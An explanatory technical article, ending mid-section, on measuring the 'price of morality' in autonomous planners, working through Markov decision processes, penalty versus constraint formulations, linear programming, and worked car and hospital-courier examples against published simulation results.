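# Measuring the price of morality in autonomous planners

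## Planners, policies and ethical constraints

The price of morality is a measure of how much worse an autonomous system does its task when it must also obey an ethical rule. For example, a self-driving car might reach an office soonest by speeding past a school. A rule that makes it slow down there protects the children but lengthens the trip. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein expressed this loss as a single number and named it in *An Integrated Approach to Moral Autonomous Systems* (2020). They applied the measure to simulated driving in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (2021).

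Measuring the price of morality requires a planner, a program that uses a model of the world to work out what to do in every situation that may arise. It also requires an exact measure of how well a plan does the task.

### How a planner represents a driving task

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which represents step-by-step choice under chance. Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett (2023), in *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making*, list its four parts: a set of states, or situations the agent may be in; a set of actions; a transition function, which gives the probability that an action in one state leads to another; and a reward function, which gives the immediate payoff of an action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

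Suppose the car has just turned onto a mile-long street past the school, where the speed limit is 25 miles per hour. The pavement is quiet on 80% of mornings and crowded on 20%. The car observes whether the pavement is crowded, then drives at 15, 25 or 35 miles per hour. The last stretch of road takes 80 seconds whatever the car did before. (The speeds and the traffic odds match the city streets in the 2021 simulations; the route is invented.) The states are the quiet school street, the crowded school street, the last stretch and the office. The reward is minus the travel time in seconds, so the school street yields −240, −144 or −103 depending on the speed.

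A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, possibly by chance. This car has nine policies that don't involve chance, since it can pair any of three speeds on a quiet morning with any of three on a crowded one. The value of a policy in a given state is the total reward the car can expect from there on, with later rewards discounted. Discounting multiplies a reward by a factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, for every step of delay, which keeps the total finite when the process has no end. With γ at 0.9, the reward of −80 for the last stretch is worth −72 when the car is still on the school street. A policy's value there is then −175 if the car drives at 35 miles per hour, −216 at 25 and −312 at 15.

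The best value attainable from a state s, written V(s), satisfies an equation that Richard Bellman introduced in the 1950s:

V(s) = max over a of Σ T(s, a, s′) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Here a is an action, T is the probability that it leads to state s′, R is the reward for that step, and the sum runs over all the states s′ that may follow. In words, the best plan from any state is to take the best action now and then follow the best plan from whichever state results. For the car, the planner can work backwards from the office, and it chooses 35 miles per hour every morning regardless of the crowd, because the reward counts only time. Svegliato and his co-authors call such a policy the optimal amoral policy, where "amoral" means only that no ethical rule entered the calculation.

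### Penalties in the reward, or a separate constraint

Developers can make the planner account for the school in two ways. They can add a penalty to the reward, so that speeding saves the car time but loses it points, or they can leave the reward alone and add a condition that any acceptable policy must meet. Researchers still use both methods, sometimes in the same paper. In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) train agents for a survival game either by subtracting 10 points for each violation, such as killing a harmless animal, or by capping the expected number of violations per game.

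According to *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026), most work on the values of reinforcement learning agents describes an agent that pursues a nonmoral reward under ethical constraints. In practice, researchers have mostly changed the reward itself. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) reviewed the literature up to January 2024 and listed 22 papers that modify the reward function and three that use constrained or safe learning.

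One of Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein's two objections to the penalty method is that small changes to the reward can produce large and unforeseen changes in behaviour. The school street example illustrates this with a rule from their simulations that forbids driving at 35 miles per hour at all times and at 25 when the pavement is crowded.

| Speed | Time for the mile | Quiet pavement | Crowded pavement |
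|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | 240 s | allowed | allowed |
| 25 mph | 144 s | allowed | breach |
| 35 mph | 103 s | breach | breach |

Suppose the car loses a fixed number of seconds of reward for each breach. A penalty of 40 changes nothing, because speeding on a quiet morning saves 41 seconds. A penalty of 42 makes the car keep to the limit on quiet mornings. On crowded mornings, though, the only lawful speed is 15, and speeding saves 137 seconds. So for any penalty between 42 and 136, the best policy is to respect the limit when the pavement is empty and drive past at 35 when it is full of children, which no developer would want. A penalty of 150 prevents this on this street, but on a two-mile street the savings double and the car again speeds past the children.

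A developer could attach a heavier penalty to crowded mornings, but that adds weights to find, and the search can quickly become hopeless. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) trained agents to reach a goal in a game arena while keeping a marker in view 90% of the time. They then added a rule to stay off lava and another not to run out of energy, each to hold 99% of the time, and tried seven penalty weights per rule. With the marker rule alone, every weight produced a policy that obeyed it, and many of these policies also performed well. With two rules, only two of 49 combinations gave a policy that obeyed both and still did the task well, and with three rules none of 343 did. Some of the failure must come from the learning algorithm, which cannot guarantee the best policy even for a well-chosen reward, so an exact planner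 would probably do better. A small user study in the 2021 driving paper had a similar result. Seven planning and robotics experts tried to build moral requirements into a car by editing its reward, and most of the resulting policies either broke the requirements or were slower than they needed to be.

In theory, penalties work better than these cases suggest. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) favour constraints for non-negotiable requirements, but concede in *Position* that in convex problems (those where the trade-off curve between task performance and compliance with the rule has no dents) some penalty weight recovers the constrained solution. Exact planning under a rule like the one above is such a problem. But nobody knows the right weight beforehand, and even the right weight may leave several policies tied. Suppose the car may break the rule on one trip in ten. As the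 penalty rises, the rate of breaches drops from every trip to one in five and then to none, and no penalty picks out a rate of one in ten. A planner with an explicit cap finds a policy that meets it exactly by choosing at random on some mornings.

That policy is a poor one, however, because it does all its permitted speeding on crowded mornings, when speeding saves the most time. A constraint that counts all breaches equally will go wrong in much the same way as a penalty that weights them equally.

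The other objection is that a single reward number measures the task and the ethics on one scale, while Svegliato and his colleagues hold that the two are incommensurable, meaning that they share no common measure. Whoever sets the penalty at 150 has equated endangering children with two and a half minutes, in a line of code that looks like tuning. Nashed and colleagues note that philosophers dispute whether anyone can make such conversions in a principled way. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) adds that some norms are hard to express as rewards. Its example is a home-care robot that must remind a person to take medicine, help with the shower and make breakfast, as fast as it can. Custom puts breakfast after the shower on most days and medicine after breakfast except on fasting days. Rewarding speed is easy, but it is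 hard to write a reward that also accounts for these customs.

Separating ethical constraints still requires a value judgement, because someone has to choose the forbidden speeds, and a rule that permits some breaches implies an exchange rate. But separation makes that judgement more visible. Ramirez and colleagues argue that others can check and contest a stated limit, whereas a developer can relax a requirement just as surely by lowering a penalty weight and pass the change off as routine adjustment.

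Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, instead make ethics part of what the agent maximizes. Their ideal agent has one true ethical utility function, which it cannot observe directly and must infer from its observations as it acts. The advantage is that the agent can learn what is right, whereas a rule-based system needs its rules in advance. But the agent has no task value separate from its ethics, so it is unclear how much value it gives up by acting ethically.

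### The ethically compliant autonomous system

Svegliato and his colleagues instead propose a design with three parts, which they call an ethically compliant autonomous system. The decision-making model, for instance an MDP, contains the information the system needs to do its task. For a car, this is the map, the speeds and the travel times. The ethical context contains the information needed to judge conduct, such as which combinations of speed and pedestrian traffic are dangerous. The moral principle is a function that uses the other two parts to label a policy moral or immoral. In the 2020 version, an engineer chooses the representation of the task and an ethicist chooses the ethical context, and either can replace one part without changing the other.

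On the school street the ethical context is the list of forbidden states in the table, and the moral principle labels a policy moral if it has no chance of entering any of them. Of the nine policies, two pass: 15 or 25 miles per hour when quiet, and 15 when crowded. The system then solves

maximize V^π over all policies π, subject to ρ(π)

where V^π is the value of policy π and ρ(π) is the requirement that the moral principle label it moral. The solution is the optimal moral policy, which here means 25 on quiet mornings and 15 on crowded ones.

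The principle applies to a whole policy, whereas the "ethical governor" that the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed in 2008 checks each action as it comes up. A governor can therefore stop the car from speeding but cannot send it down a different road ten minutes earlier.

Some principles need much more context than a list of states. *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities* (Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, 2021) considers a car that merges from two lanes into one under a utilitarian principle, which requires it to minimize the expected driving time of everyone on the road. The ethical context must then include models of the other drivers and of how the car's moves affect them.

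None of this guarantees good conduct in the world. Svegliato and his colleagues acknowledge that compliance is limited by the accuracy of the model, the context and the principle. A car whose context covers pedestrians but not wildlife will be no safer for deer, and Svegliato and his colleagues want the owner's manual to state this limitation.

### Why separation makes a price measurable

With this design the planner can solve the same problem twice, once with the moral rule and once without. The states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and discount stay the same, and the rule only shrinks the set of admissible policies. Any difference in value is therefore due to the rule. The rule can never increase the value, since the planner could also choose any moral policy without it. If the best policy for the task is already moral, the two values are equal.

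The value falls from −175 to −216 on a quiet morning, a loss of 41 seconds, and to −312 on a crowded one, a loss of 137 seconds. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein combined such state-by-state losses into one figure, using one of several possible methods.

Putting a penalty in the reward distorts this comparison. The score of a penalized car combines seconds with penalties, so raising the penalty changes the scale of the score. The developer can still remove the penalties and count only the seconds, but the result is the time lost under a particular penalty weight. The developer can't assume that this weight corresponds to any rule without checking how the car behaves with it.

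The comparison also needs a single model detailed enough for both the task and the ethical rule. The task alone doesn't require recording whether the pavement is crowded, but Nashed and colleagues observe that ethical norms may require such extra detail. If a developer added it only for the ethical planner, the difference in value could reflect the change of model as well as the rule. In either case, the loss is calculated within the model. If the real street takes longer than the model assumes, the real detour may too.

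### Rules that no policy can satisfy

Sometimes the planner finds no moral policy. A system is realizable if at least one policy satisfies its moral principle, and unrealizable otherwise. If the rule forbade every speed on a crowded school street, and the car were already on it, all nine policies would fail. With no optimal moral policy, there would be no second value to compare and so no price of morality. In their experiments with several ethical theories, Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein found that whether a solution exists in a given scenario can depend on the theory. A penalized planner never reports this problem, because it always returns the policy with the best score, even if every policy breaks the rule.

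When a system is unrealizable, its designers advise developers to reconsider the moral implications and then, if it is safe, enlarge the decision-making model or adjust the ethical context. For the car, this might mean adding a side road to the map or shortening the list of forbidden states.

Svegliato and his co-authors introduce realizability for cases in which ethics and the task exclude each other, but the formal condition requires only that some policy satisfy the principle, even if that policy never finishes the task. In their driving model, a car may also stay where it is, at a cost of 120 seconds per step. If a rule closed the only road out of the car's home, staying there forever would satisfy the rule, so the system would count as realizable. With γ at 0.9, the value of never leaving is −1,200. The price of that rule would be large but finite, and would not show that the car never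 arrives.

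## How the price of morality is defined and calculated

The rule on the school street costs the car 41 seconds on a quiet morning and 137 on a crowded one. In their 2020 definition, Svegliato and colleagues keep only the largest such loss:

ψ = max over s of |V^M(s) − V^A(s)|

Here V^M(s) and V^A(s) are the values of the optimal moral and amoral policies in state s, and ψ is the price of morality. The paper defines ψ as a "maximum norm", the largest absolute difference between the two values in any state. The two policies do equally well on the last stretch of road and at the office, so the four losses are 41, 137, 0 and 0 seconds, and the price is 137 seconds.

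In their 2021 paper on moral communities, Nashed and colleagues list the mean, median and sum of the losses as alternatives to the maximum. For the school street, these are 44.5, 20.5 and 178 seconds. The researchers prefer the maximum because it is conservative, capturing the largest change, and because an average can hide a few badly affected states. The maximum is also less sensitive to how the road is divided into states. If a developer splits the last stretch into ten short segments, nothing changes on the road, but the model gains nine states with no loss and the mean falls from 44.5 seconds to 14, while the maximum stays at 137.

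The figure is "conservative" in that it errs towards overstating the time lost because of the rule. The car loses 137 seconds on one morning in five and 41 seconds on the others, for an average loss of 60 seconds (0.8 × 41 + 0.2 × 137).

The 2020 paper calculates one price, for a simulated robot that crosses a library laid out as a grid. The robot moves one square at a time and has a small chance of slipping sideways. It has two duties, to operate quietly and to respect people's personal space. The optimal moral policy takes a longer path than the amoral one, at a price of 12.7, or 15.2%. Svegliato and colleagues don't give the reward for a move, so readers can't convert 12.7 into steps or seconds. If the percentage is relative to the value of the amoral policy, as in their 2021 paper, that value has a magnitude of about 84.

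### Finding the two policies with a linear program

A linear program asks for the largest value of a weighted sum, subject to conditions that are also weighted sums. Alan Manne showed in 1960 how to solve a Markov decision process this way, and Svegliato and colleagues add one condition to his program. The unknowns are occupancy measures. The occupancy measure μ(s, a) is the discounted number of times the agent can expect to take action a in state s. The program is

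maximize Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a), summed over all states s and actions a

subject to

- Σ μ(s′, a) = d(s′) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) μ(s, a), for every state s′ (the left side sums over a, the right side over s and a)
- μ(s, a) ≥ 0, for every s and a
- c(μ), the moral constraint

where r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward of an action and d(s′) is the probability that the agent starts in s′. The first condition is the flow constraint. It makes the number of visits to a state equal the number of starts there plus the discounted arrivals from other states. Without it, the program could credit the car with any number of arrivals at the office and no driving. According to *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026), every valid set of counts corresponds to some policy, so a search over counts covers exactly what a search over policies would.

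The published programs need one correction because Svegliato and colleagues omit the transition probabilities from the objective. As printed, it would count the reward for every conceivable outcome in full. The standard form averages the reward over the possible outcomes, as in *TRAM* (2024), a paper on agents that adapt to risk.

On the school street, the car starts in the quiet state with probability 0.8 and in the crowded state with probability 0.2. Without the rule, the program assigns all of both probabilities to driving at 35 miles per hour. The count for the last stretch is 0.9 because the car always reaches it, but one step later. The total is −103 − 0.9 × 80 = −175.

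The moral constraint then removes some of the options. If it is a list of forbidden states, it requires a count of zero for every action that could lead to one of them. On the school street, the program now puts 0.8 on driving at 25 in the quiet state and 0.2 on driving at 15 in the crowded one, for a total of −235. The difference between this and the total without the constraint is the average loss of 60 seconds.

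A rule about duties adds one constraint to the program, which keeps the expected total penalty for neglected duties below a tolerance. In their 2021 driving paper, Svegliato and colleagues call a principle linear if its constraint is a weighted sum of the counts. Standard methods such as the simplex algorithm can then solve the program. Other principles may need slower, nonlinear methods. Some rules concern the value of being in a state instead of the actions taken there. One example is the "veil of ignorance" principle of Nashed and colleagues, which bounds the gap between the agent's prospects and other people's. They add it to the primal form of the program, which solves for the values of states directly.

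The program returns one number per run, the value averaged over the starting states, so finding the maximum takes extra steps. The developer first turns the counts into a policy, in which the probability of taking action a in state s is μ(s, a) divided by the total count for s. The developer then calculates the value of both policies in every state and finds the largest gap.

### A courier robot and a closed ward

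The maximum and the loss from the starting state can differ considerably. For example, a hypothetical courier robot carries samples to a hospital laboratory, with a reward of minus one per minute and no discounting. The fastest route from its dock, S, takes six minutes to a corridor, K, outside a ward, and four more through the ward. Going round the ward takes 14 minutes from S, or 12 from K, where the robot has to double back.

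| Robot is at | Through the ward | Round the ward | Loss if the ward is closed | Loss as a share of the faster time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 10 min | 14 min | 4 min | 40% |
| K | 4 min | 12 min | 8 min | 200% |

If the hospital bans the robot from the ward, the price of morality at K is 8 minutes. A robot that starts from S never loses those 8 minutes, because under the ban it goes around the ward from the start and never reaches K. Without the ban, it passes through K but loses no time there. The ban makes deliveries from S take 4 minutes longer, which is the start-state price, V^A(S) − V^M(S).

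The larger figure would matter if robots could be at K, for example because a nurse hands them samples there. If one delivery in ten began at K, the average loss would be 4.4 minutes. A developer who wants the advantages of a maximum could also take it only over the states that the compliant robot can reach. That gives 4 minutes for the courier and still 137 seconds for the car, because crowded mornings do happen. Nashed and colleagues chose the maximum because an average may hide badly affected states, and that reason applies equally to this narrower version.

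Using the maximum can also give very different rules the same price. For example, a rule that added 8 minutes to every delivery would have the same price as this ban.

### States that the program never visits

The linear program also doesn't determine what the courier robot would do at K. If the robot starts at S and the ward is closed, the solution has a count of one for going round from S and zero for everything else, so the formula for recovering the policy divides zero by zero at K. Tercan and Ozay (2025) observe in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that the policy in such a state can be anything, since the agent never gets there. That is harmless for someone who only wants to run the robot, but it affects the price, which is the largest loss over a set of states that includes K. If the software picks "go round" at K, the loss there is 8 minutes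 and so is the price. If it picks "enter the ward", the loss at K is zero and the price is 4 minutes. If the robot can also wait and the software picks that, the robot waits at K forever and the price is infinite. All three policies satisfy the program and take 14 minutes from S.

Svegliato and colleagues state the moral principle more strictly than the program's constraint enforces it. The stated principle forbids any action, in any state, that could lead to a forbidden state, so it would exclude the second policy but not the third. Their argument that every principle translates into a constraint on counts relies on the same division, so it fails wherever the total count is zero. They give no rule for those cases. The library robot's slips would give some squares beside its path small positive counts, so the program determines its policy there. Their simulated car always starts from a single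 location, so the program does not determine its policy in places its route avoids.

A developer can fix this by giving every state some chance of being the starting state, or by solving the problem separately from each state. Under a flat ban, either fix gives 8 minutes for the courier, because the best permitted action at K doesn't depend on where the robot started. A planner can also compute an amoral policy that is optimal from every state at once. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) explains that such a policy always exists, although a policy that is optimal for one starting point may choose badly in other states.

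Rules that limit breaches on average are harder. Tercan and Ozay point out that a constrained process may have no policy that is best from every starting point. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives an example with two states. In one, the agent can make a move that earns reward but counts against its limit, and time spent in the other offsets such moves. How often the agent should make the move depends on its chance of starting in each state.

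Suppose the hospital lets the courier through the ward on one delivery in ten. Under the best policy from S, the courier goes through on a tenth of trips, and the average delivery takes 13.6 minutes, a loss of 3.6. The courier always enters the ward when it is at K under this policy, so it loses nothing there, and the maximum loss is 3.6 minutes. But if the developer instead solves the problem starting from K, the same limit lets the courier through on only one trip in ten. The average time from K is 11.2 minutes, and the loss is 7.2.

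*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) discusses a similar puzzle from a 1996 paper by Haviv, in which a policy is optimal from the start but not in a state that the agent reaches later. Chong et al. resolve it by changing the constraint as the agent moves. A courier that has reached K on one of its permitted trips then has full permission to enter, rather than a tenth of a permission. This makes the plan consistent, but it doesn't settle which loss a developer should report at K. For a rule of this kind, ψ is a single number only once the developer specifies which problem each state's value belongs to.

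### Properties of the start-state price

The start-state price needs only the two totals from the linear program. If s₀ is the starting state, Π the set of all policies and Π_ρ the set of those that satisfy the rule, it is

P = max over Π of V^π(s₀) − max over Π_ρ of V^π(s₀)

The price of morality is never negative, because Π contains every policy in Π_ρ. Adding a rule cannot enlarge Π_ρ, so it cannot lower the price. Both results assume that the planner finds the exact optimum with and without the rules. An agent that learns or plans approximately can do better with a rule than without it, and its measured gap is then negative.

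The price is zero exactly when at least one optimal amoral policy complies with the rule, because the best compliant policy then scores as well as any policy. A rule with a price of zero isn't necessarily redundant, since other optimal amoral policies may break it. If the route around the ward also took 10 minutes, for example, the ban would have a price of zero, but a robot without the ban might still go through the ward because both routes would earn the same reward.

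An unrealizable rule leaves Π_ρ empty, so it has no price. A realizable rule can still have an infinite price. If the hospital closes both routes but lets the robot wait at its dock, waiting complies with the rule. Without discounting, the cost of waiting grows without limit, so the price is infinite. If the hospital also forbids waiting, no policy complies and there is no price. Nashed and colleagues note that an act-utilitarian rule always leaves some policy available, but the price may be unbounded.

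The closed routes also show that the price of several rules together can differ from the sum of their separate prices. Banning the ward adds 4 minutes, and banning the way round adds nothing because the robot was already going through the ward, but both bans together stop the deliveries. A developer who prices each rule separately will learn little about the price of the whole set.

### Units and percentages

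The price is in whatever units the reward uses, which for the courier are minutes. If the developer counts seconds instead, the price becomes 240, though the robot behaves as before. To compare tasks, Svegliato and colleagues therefore report their 2021 results as percentages of the value of the optimal amoral policy:

relative price = 100 × price ÷ |V^A|

Expressing the price as a percentage removes the unit and distinguishes a four-minute delay on a ten-minute errand from the same delay on a two-hour one. The percentage has two weaknesses.

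V^A has a different value in every state, and Svegliato and colleagues don't say which state's value they divide by. The courier's maximum price is 200% if we divide by the time from K and 80% if we divide by the time from S.

A percentage also depends on where the reward scale has its zero. Suppose the developer gives the robot a bonus for arriving. The robot always arrives, with or without the ban, so the bonus raises both values equally and changes no decision. The start-state price remains 4 minutes, but the relative price changes. With a bonus of 100, the values are 90 and 86, and the relative price falls from 40% to 4.4%. With a bonus of 12, the values are 2 and −2, and it rises to 200%. With a bonus of 10, the amoral value is zero and the percentage is undefined.

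Travel time has a natural zero, so the 40% means that the trip takes 40% longer. Many rewards combine time with bonuses for success, and then the percentage depends partly on the size of the bonus the developer chose. Reporting the loss in task units, alongside the time the task normally takes, avoids this problem.

### Price of fairness, price of anarchy and regret

Several older measures look similar. The closest is the price of fairness, which Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis introduced in 2011 for the division of resources among people. Caragiannis and colleagues developed the idea independently. In the version by Bertsimas and his co-authors it is

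price of fairness = (U_max − U_fair) ÷ U_max

where U_max is the highest total benefit of any division and U_fair is the total benefit of the fair one. Suppose a hospital shares ten hours of courier time between two clinics, one of which gets three deliveries done per hour and the other one. The highest total is 30 deliveries, all for the first clinic. Equal hours give 20, so the price of fairness is a third.

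Like the price of morality, the price of fairness compares the best outcome with and without a rule. But its formula totals the benefit to the people the rule protects, so it weighs what some of them lose against what others gain. In the courier example, the value counts only minutes and leaves out the patients' sleep, so the price of morality measures what the courier loses by following the rule but not what the patients gain.

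*The Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods* (2019) defines the overall price of a fairness notion as the largest price across all possible problems of a given kind, so a designer can know how bad the loss could get before knowing the details of a problem. Svegliato and colleagues instead take the maximum over the states of one problem, so a designer can't infer the price in one hospital from a price of 8 minutes in another. The 2019 paper also defines a "strong" price of fairness, which measures the loss in the worst fair division instead of the best. A strong price of morality would be of little use for the courier, because the worst way to obey the ban is to wait at the dock forever. The ordinary price, however, assumes that the planner can find the best compliant policy.

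The price of anarchy measures the loss when there is no coordination. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (2009), in *Worst-case Equilibria*, define it as

R = max cost ÷ opt

where opt is the lowest cost that a coordinated system could achieve. The maximum runs over Nash equilibria, which are situations in which no participant can do better by changing its behaviour alone. In their simplest case, two computers each send one unit of traffic over either of two identical links. If each chooses at random, neither can gain by switching, but half the time both pick the same link. The busiest link then carries 1.5 units on average. A coordinator would put one unit on each, so R is 1.5. A system that loses nothing has a price of anarchy of 1, whereas the price of morality would be 0. The bigger difference is that the price of anarchy is a cost of having no common rule, and the price of morality is a cost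 of having one.

Regret compares a policy with the best policy available:

regret of π = V*(s₀) − V^π(s₀)

where V* is the value of that best policy. The start-state price is the regret of the optimal moral policy when the comparison is with all policies. If the comparison is only with compliant policies, the optimal moral policy has no regret. The distinction matters when a real system is slow. Suppose a courier obeys the ban and takes 17 minutes from S. It loses 7 minutes compared with a robot that cuts through the ward, but only 4 of them are the price of morality. The other 3 are regret, because a better planner could have obeyed the same ban in 14.

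Tercan and Ozay extend regret to policies that break a constraint. They loosen the limit just enough for the policy to meet it, then compare the policy with the best one under the looser limit. A courier that breaks the ban in one of every ten trips and averages 13.8 minutes is faster than the best courier that always obeys it, which averages 14. But the best policy that breaks the ban equally often averages 13.6, so the courier has a regret of 0.2 minutes.

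## What obeying ethical rules costs a simulated car

In their 2021 driving paper, Svegliato and colleagues published 21 prices, one for each combination of seven sets of rules and three trips across a simulated city. The prices range from 7.15% to 94.43%. The reward depends only on travel time, so apart from the effect of discounting, a price of 20% means a trip 20% longer.

### The simulated city

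The city is an invented map of places such as a school, a college, a train station and an office. Three kinds of road connect them: city streets with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour (mph), county roads with a limit of 45 mph and highways with a limit of 75 mph. On each road the car can drive at the limit, 10 mph above it or 10 mph below it. Turning onto a road takes 5 seconds, and every 10 mph of acceleration takes 2 seconds. Cruising time is the length of the road divided by the car's speed.

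After each turn, the car observes whether pedestrian traffic is light (probability 0.8) or heavy (probability 0.2). These odds are the same on every road, so the car unrealistically meets heavy pedestrian traffic on one highway drive in five. Pedestrians can't step into the road or slow the car down, and the model has no crashes or other vehicles. Without an ethical rule, the car therefore takes the shortest route at 10 mph over the limit, whatever the traffic.

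### Seven sets of rules

Svegliato and colleagues based the rules on simplified versions of three ethical theories.

- Divine command theory holds that an act is right or wrong because a divine being commands or forbids it. In the simulation, this becomes a list of forbidden states. The short list contains every road at 10 mph over the limit, and the long list adds every road at the limit when pedestrian traffic is heavy.
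- The theory of prima facie duties, which the philosopher W. D. Ross proposed in 1930, holds that people have several basic duties that can conflict. The simulated car has a duty to drive carefully and a duty to drive smoothly, which it neglects by crawling along a quiet road. The tolerance for neglected duties is 3, 6 or 9.
- Virtue ethics asks what a person of good character would do. The simulated car must imitate example trips by model drivers. "Cautious" examples keep to the limit in light traffic and drive 10 mph below it in heavy traffic. "Proactive" examples avoid highways and crowded places, including the school and the college.

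The table gives the relative prices in percent.

| Rule | Setting | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden states | short list | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Forbidden states | long list | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Duties | tolerance 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Duties | tolerance 6 | 11.96 | 11.80 | 21.37 |
| Duties | tolerance 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Imitation | cautious | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
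| Imitation | cautious and proactive | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

Under the short list, the fastest permitted policy is to drive at the limit everywhere. Under the long list, the car still takes the shortest route but slows to 10 mph below the limit in heavy traffic. Imitating the cautious examples produces the same driving, so the two rows have the same price.

The duties allow some speeding, and the price of morality falls as the tolerance grows. With a tolerance of 9, the car drives as it would under the long list except on the first road. There it sometimes speeds in light traffic, and it drives at the limit in heavy traffic instead of slowing down.

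Only the proactive examples change the route. In the trip Svegliato and colleagues illustrate, the car without an ethical rule takes three roads from home to the office, past the train station and the gas station. The car that follows the proactive examples takes five roads, past the train station, the pizza place, the grocery store and the town hall.

The detour explains why the bottom row varies so much. Compared with cautious driving on the shortest route, the proactive examples lengthen the first trip by 16%, the second by 59% and the third by 2%. The shortest route on the third trip probably includes little highway. That would also explain why the short list lengthens that trip the most, because a ban on speeding adds more time on slower roads.

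The bottom row also conflicts with the paper's definition of the imitation rule, which lets the car take any action that at least one model driver took in the same state. Adding proactive drivers to the cautious ones therefore can't remove any of the car's options, so it can't raise the price. The simulation presumably required the car to satisfy both sets of examples at once.

### Why the prices are this large

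Most of the table follows from the speeds that Svegliato and colleagues let the car choose. Leave out turning, acceleration and discounting, and consider a road with speed limit v. A mile takes 1/(v + 10) hours at 10 mph over the limit and 1/v hours at the limit. The relative price of banning speeding is therefore

(1/v) ÷ (1/(v + 10)) − 1 = 10/v

If the car must also drive 10 mph below the limit in heavy traffic, the average mile takes 0.8/v + 0.2/(v − 10) hours. The next table gives the relative price of both rules on each type of road.

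| Road | Speeds (mph) | No speeding | No speeding, and slower in heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| City street | 15, 25, 35 | 40% | 59% |
| County road | 35, 45, 55 | 22% | 29% |
| Highway | 65, 75, 85 | 13% | 17% |

The published cost of obeying the short list of rules is between 14.55% and 20.12%, though a trip can cost from 13% to 40% depending on its mix of roads. The long list costs between 21.13% and 27.92%, within a range of 17% to 59%.

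Cruising time alone doesn't fit every trip, though. If the first trip were all cruising, a mix of roads that gave 14.55% for the short list would give at most about 19% for the long list, but the published figure is 21.13%. Turning and acceleration account for the gap. Suppose the trip covers 0.43 miles of city street, 0.5 miles of county road and 0.7 miles of highway, and the car accelerates from a standstill on each. Without a rule, the car takes 157 seconds, including 50 for turning and accelerating. Keeping to the speed limit takes 180 seconds (14.6% longer), and also slowing for heavy traffic takes 190 seconds on average (21.3% longer), both close to the published figures. Other combinations of lengths would fit equally well.

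On this trip, the car's largest loss in any single state would be about 65 seconds, or 41% of the unconstrained trip, if it found the city street crowded at the start. Svegliato and colleagues define the price as the largest loss over all states, but their figures look more like average losses from the start of the trip. The evidence for this is weak because the example's lengths are a guess based on the start of the trip.

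The prices also depend on how fast the amoral car can go. Svegliato and colleagues allow it 10 mph over the limit. If they had allowed 20, the price of banning speeding on city streets would have been 80% instead of 40%, even though the compliant car would have driven the same way. A price measured this way rises with the worst behaviour the amoral car can choose, so a higher price doesn't necessarily mean a more demanding rule.

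### Compared with which car?

The optimal amoral policy is an odd standard for a car, because it speeds past schools on crowded mornings. Keeping to the speed limit accounts for about 70% of the price of the long list on every trip, and the law already requires drivers to do that. To find what the rule about pedestrians adds for a law-abiding car, divide the two trip times. For the first trip this gives

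1.2113 ÷ 1.1455 − 1 = 5.7%

The table repeats the calculation for other rules. The short list is the baseline because a car that follows it drives at the limit. A negative number means the car is faster than the law-abiding one.

| Rule | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long list of forbidden states | 5.7% | 6.1% | 6.5% |
| Duties, tolerance 9 | −5.8% | −7.1% | −1.0% |
| Imitation, cautious and proactive | 23.0% | 68.6% | 8.5% |

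The loss from slowing down for pedestrians is about 6%, less than a third of the published figure. A car with duties and a high tolerance arrives sooner than a law-abiding car because its ethical framework permits some speeding. A loss measured against the amoral baseline could not be negative.

The right baseline depends on the question. A regulator who wants to know how much an owner could gain by removing every rule needs the amoral car as a baseline. A manufacturer deciding whether to add a pedestrian rule needs the law-abiding car, because its cars must be legal anyway. A commuter deciding whether to give up driving needs a comparison with human drivers, whom Svegliato and colleagues did not simulate. If that commuter usually drives a little over the speed limit, the loss is between the figures for the other two baselines.

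The law-abiding car isn't a complete standard of good driving either. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) lists passenger mobility, road users' safety and compliance with the traffic code among the public's expectations of automated vehicles. A car can usually meet all three, but in exceptional situations safety conflicts with the rules of the road. For example, a car might need to cross a solid line to give a cyclist more room. A car that never broke a traffic rule could score well against the legal baseline and still drive worse than a considerate person.

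The baseline also determines how much of a total price belongs to each rule. The long list has two rules, one against driving over the limit and one against driving at the limit in heavy traffic. Read literally, the heavy traffic rule forbids 25 mph on a crowded city street and permits 35. The amoral car already drives at 35, so the rule adds nothing to the price if the developer introduces it first. If the developer introduces it after the ban on speeding, it adds 6.6 percentage points on the first trip. This matters when several parties want different rules in the same car. Svegliato and colleagues suggest handling conflicts between stakeholders by requiring the car to satisfy all their principles together. The total price of the combined rules is well defined, but each party's share depends on the order in which the developer adds them.

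### Harm avoided earns no credit

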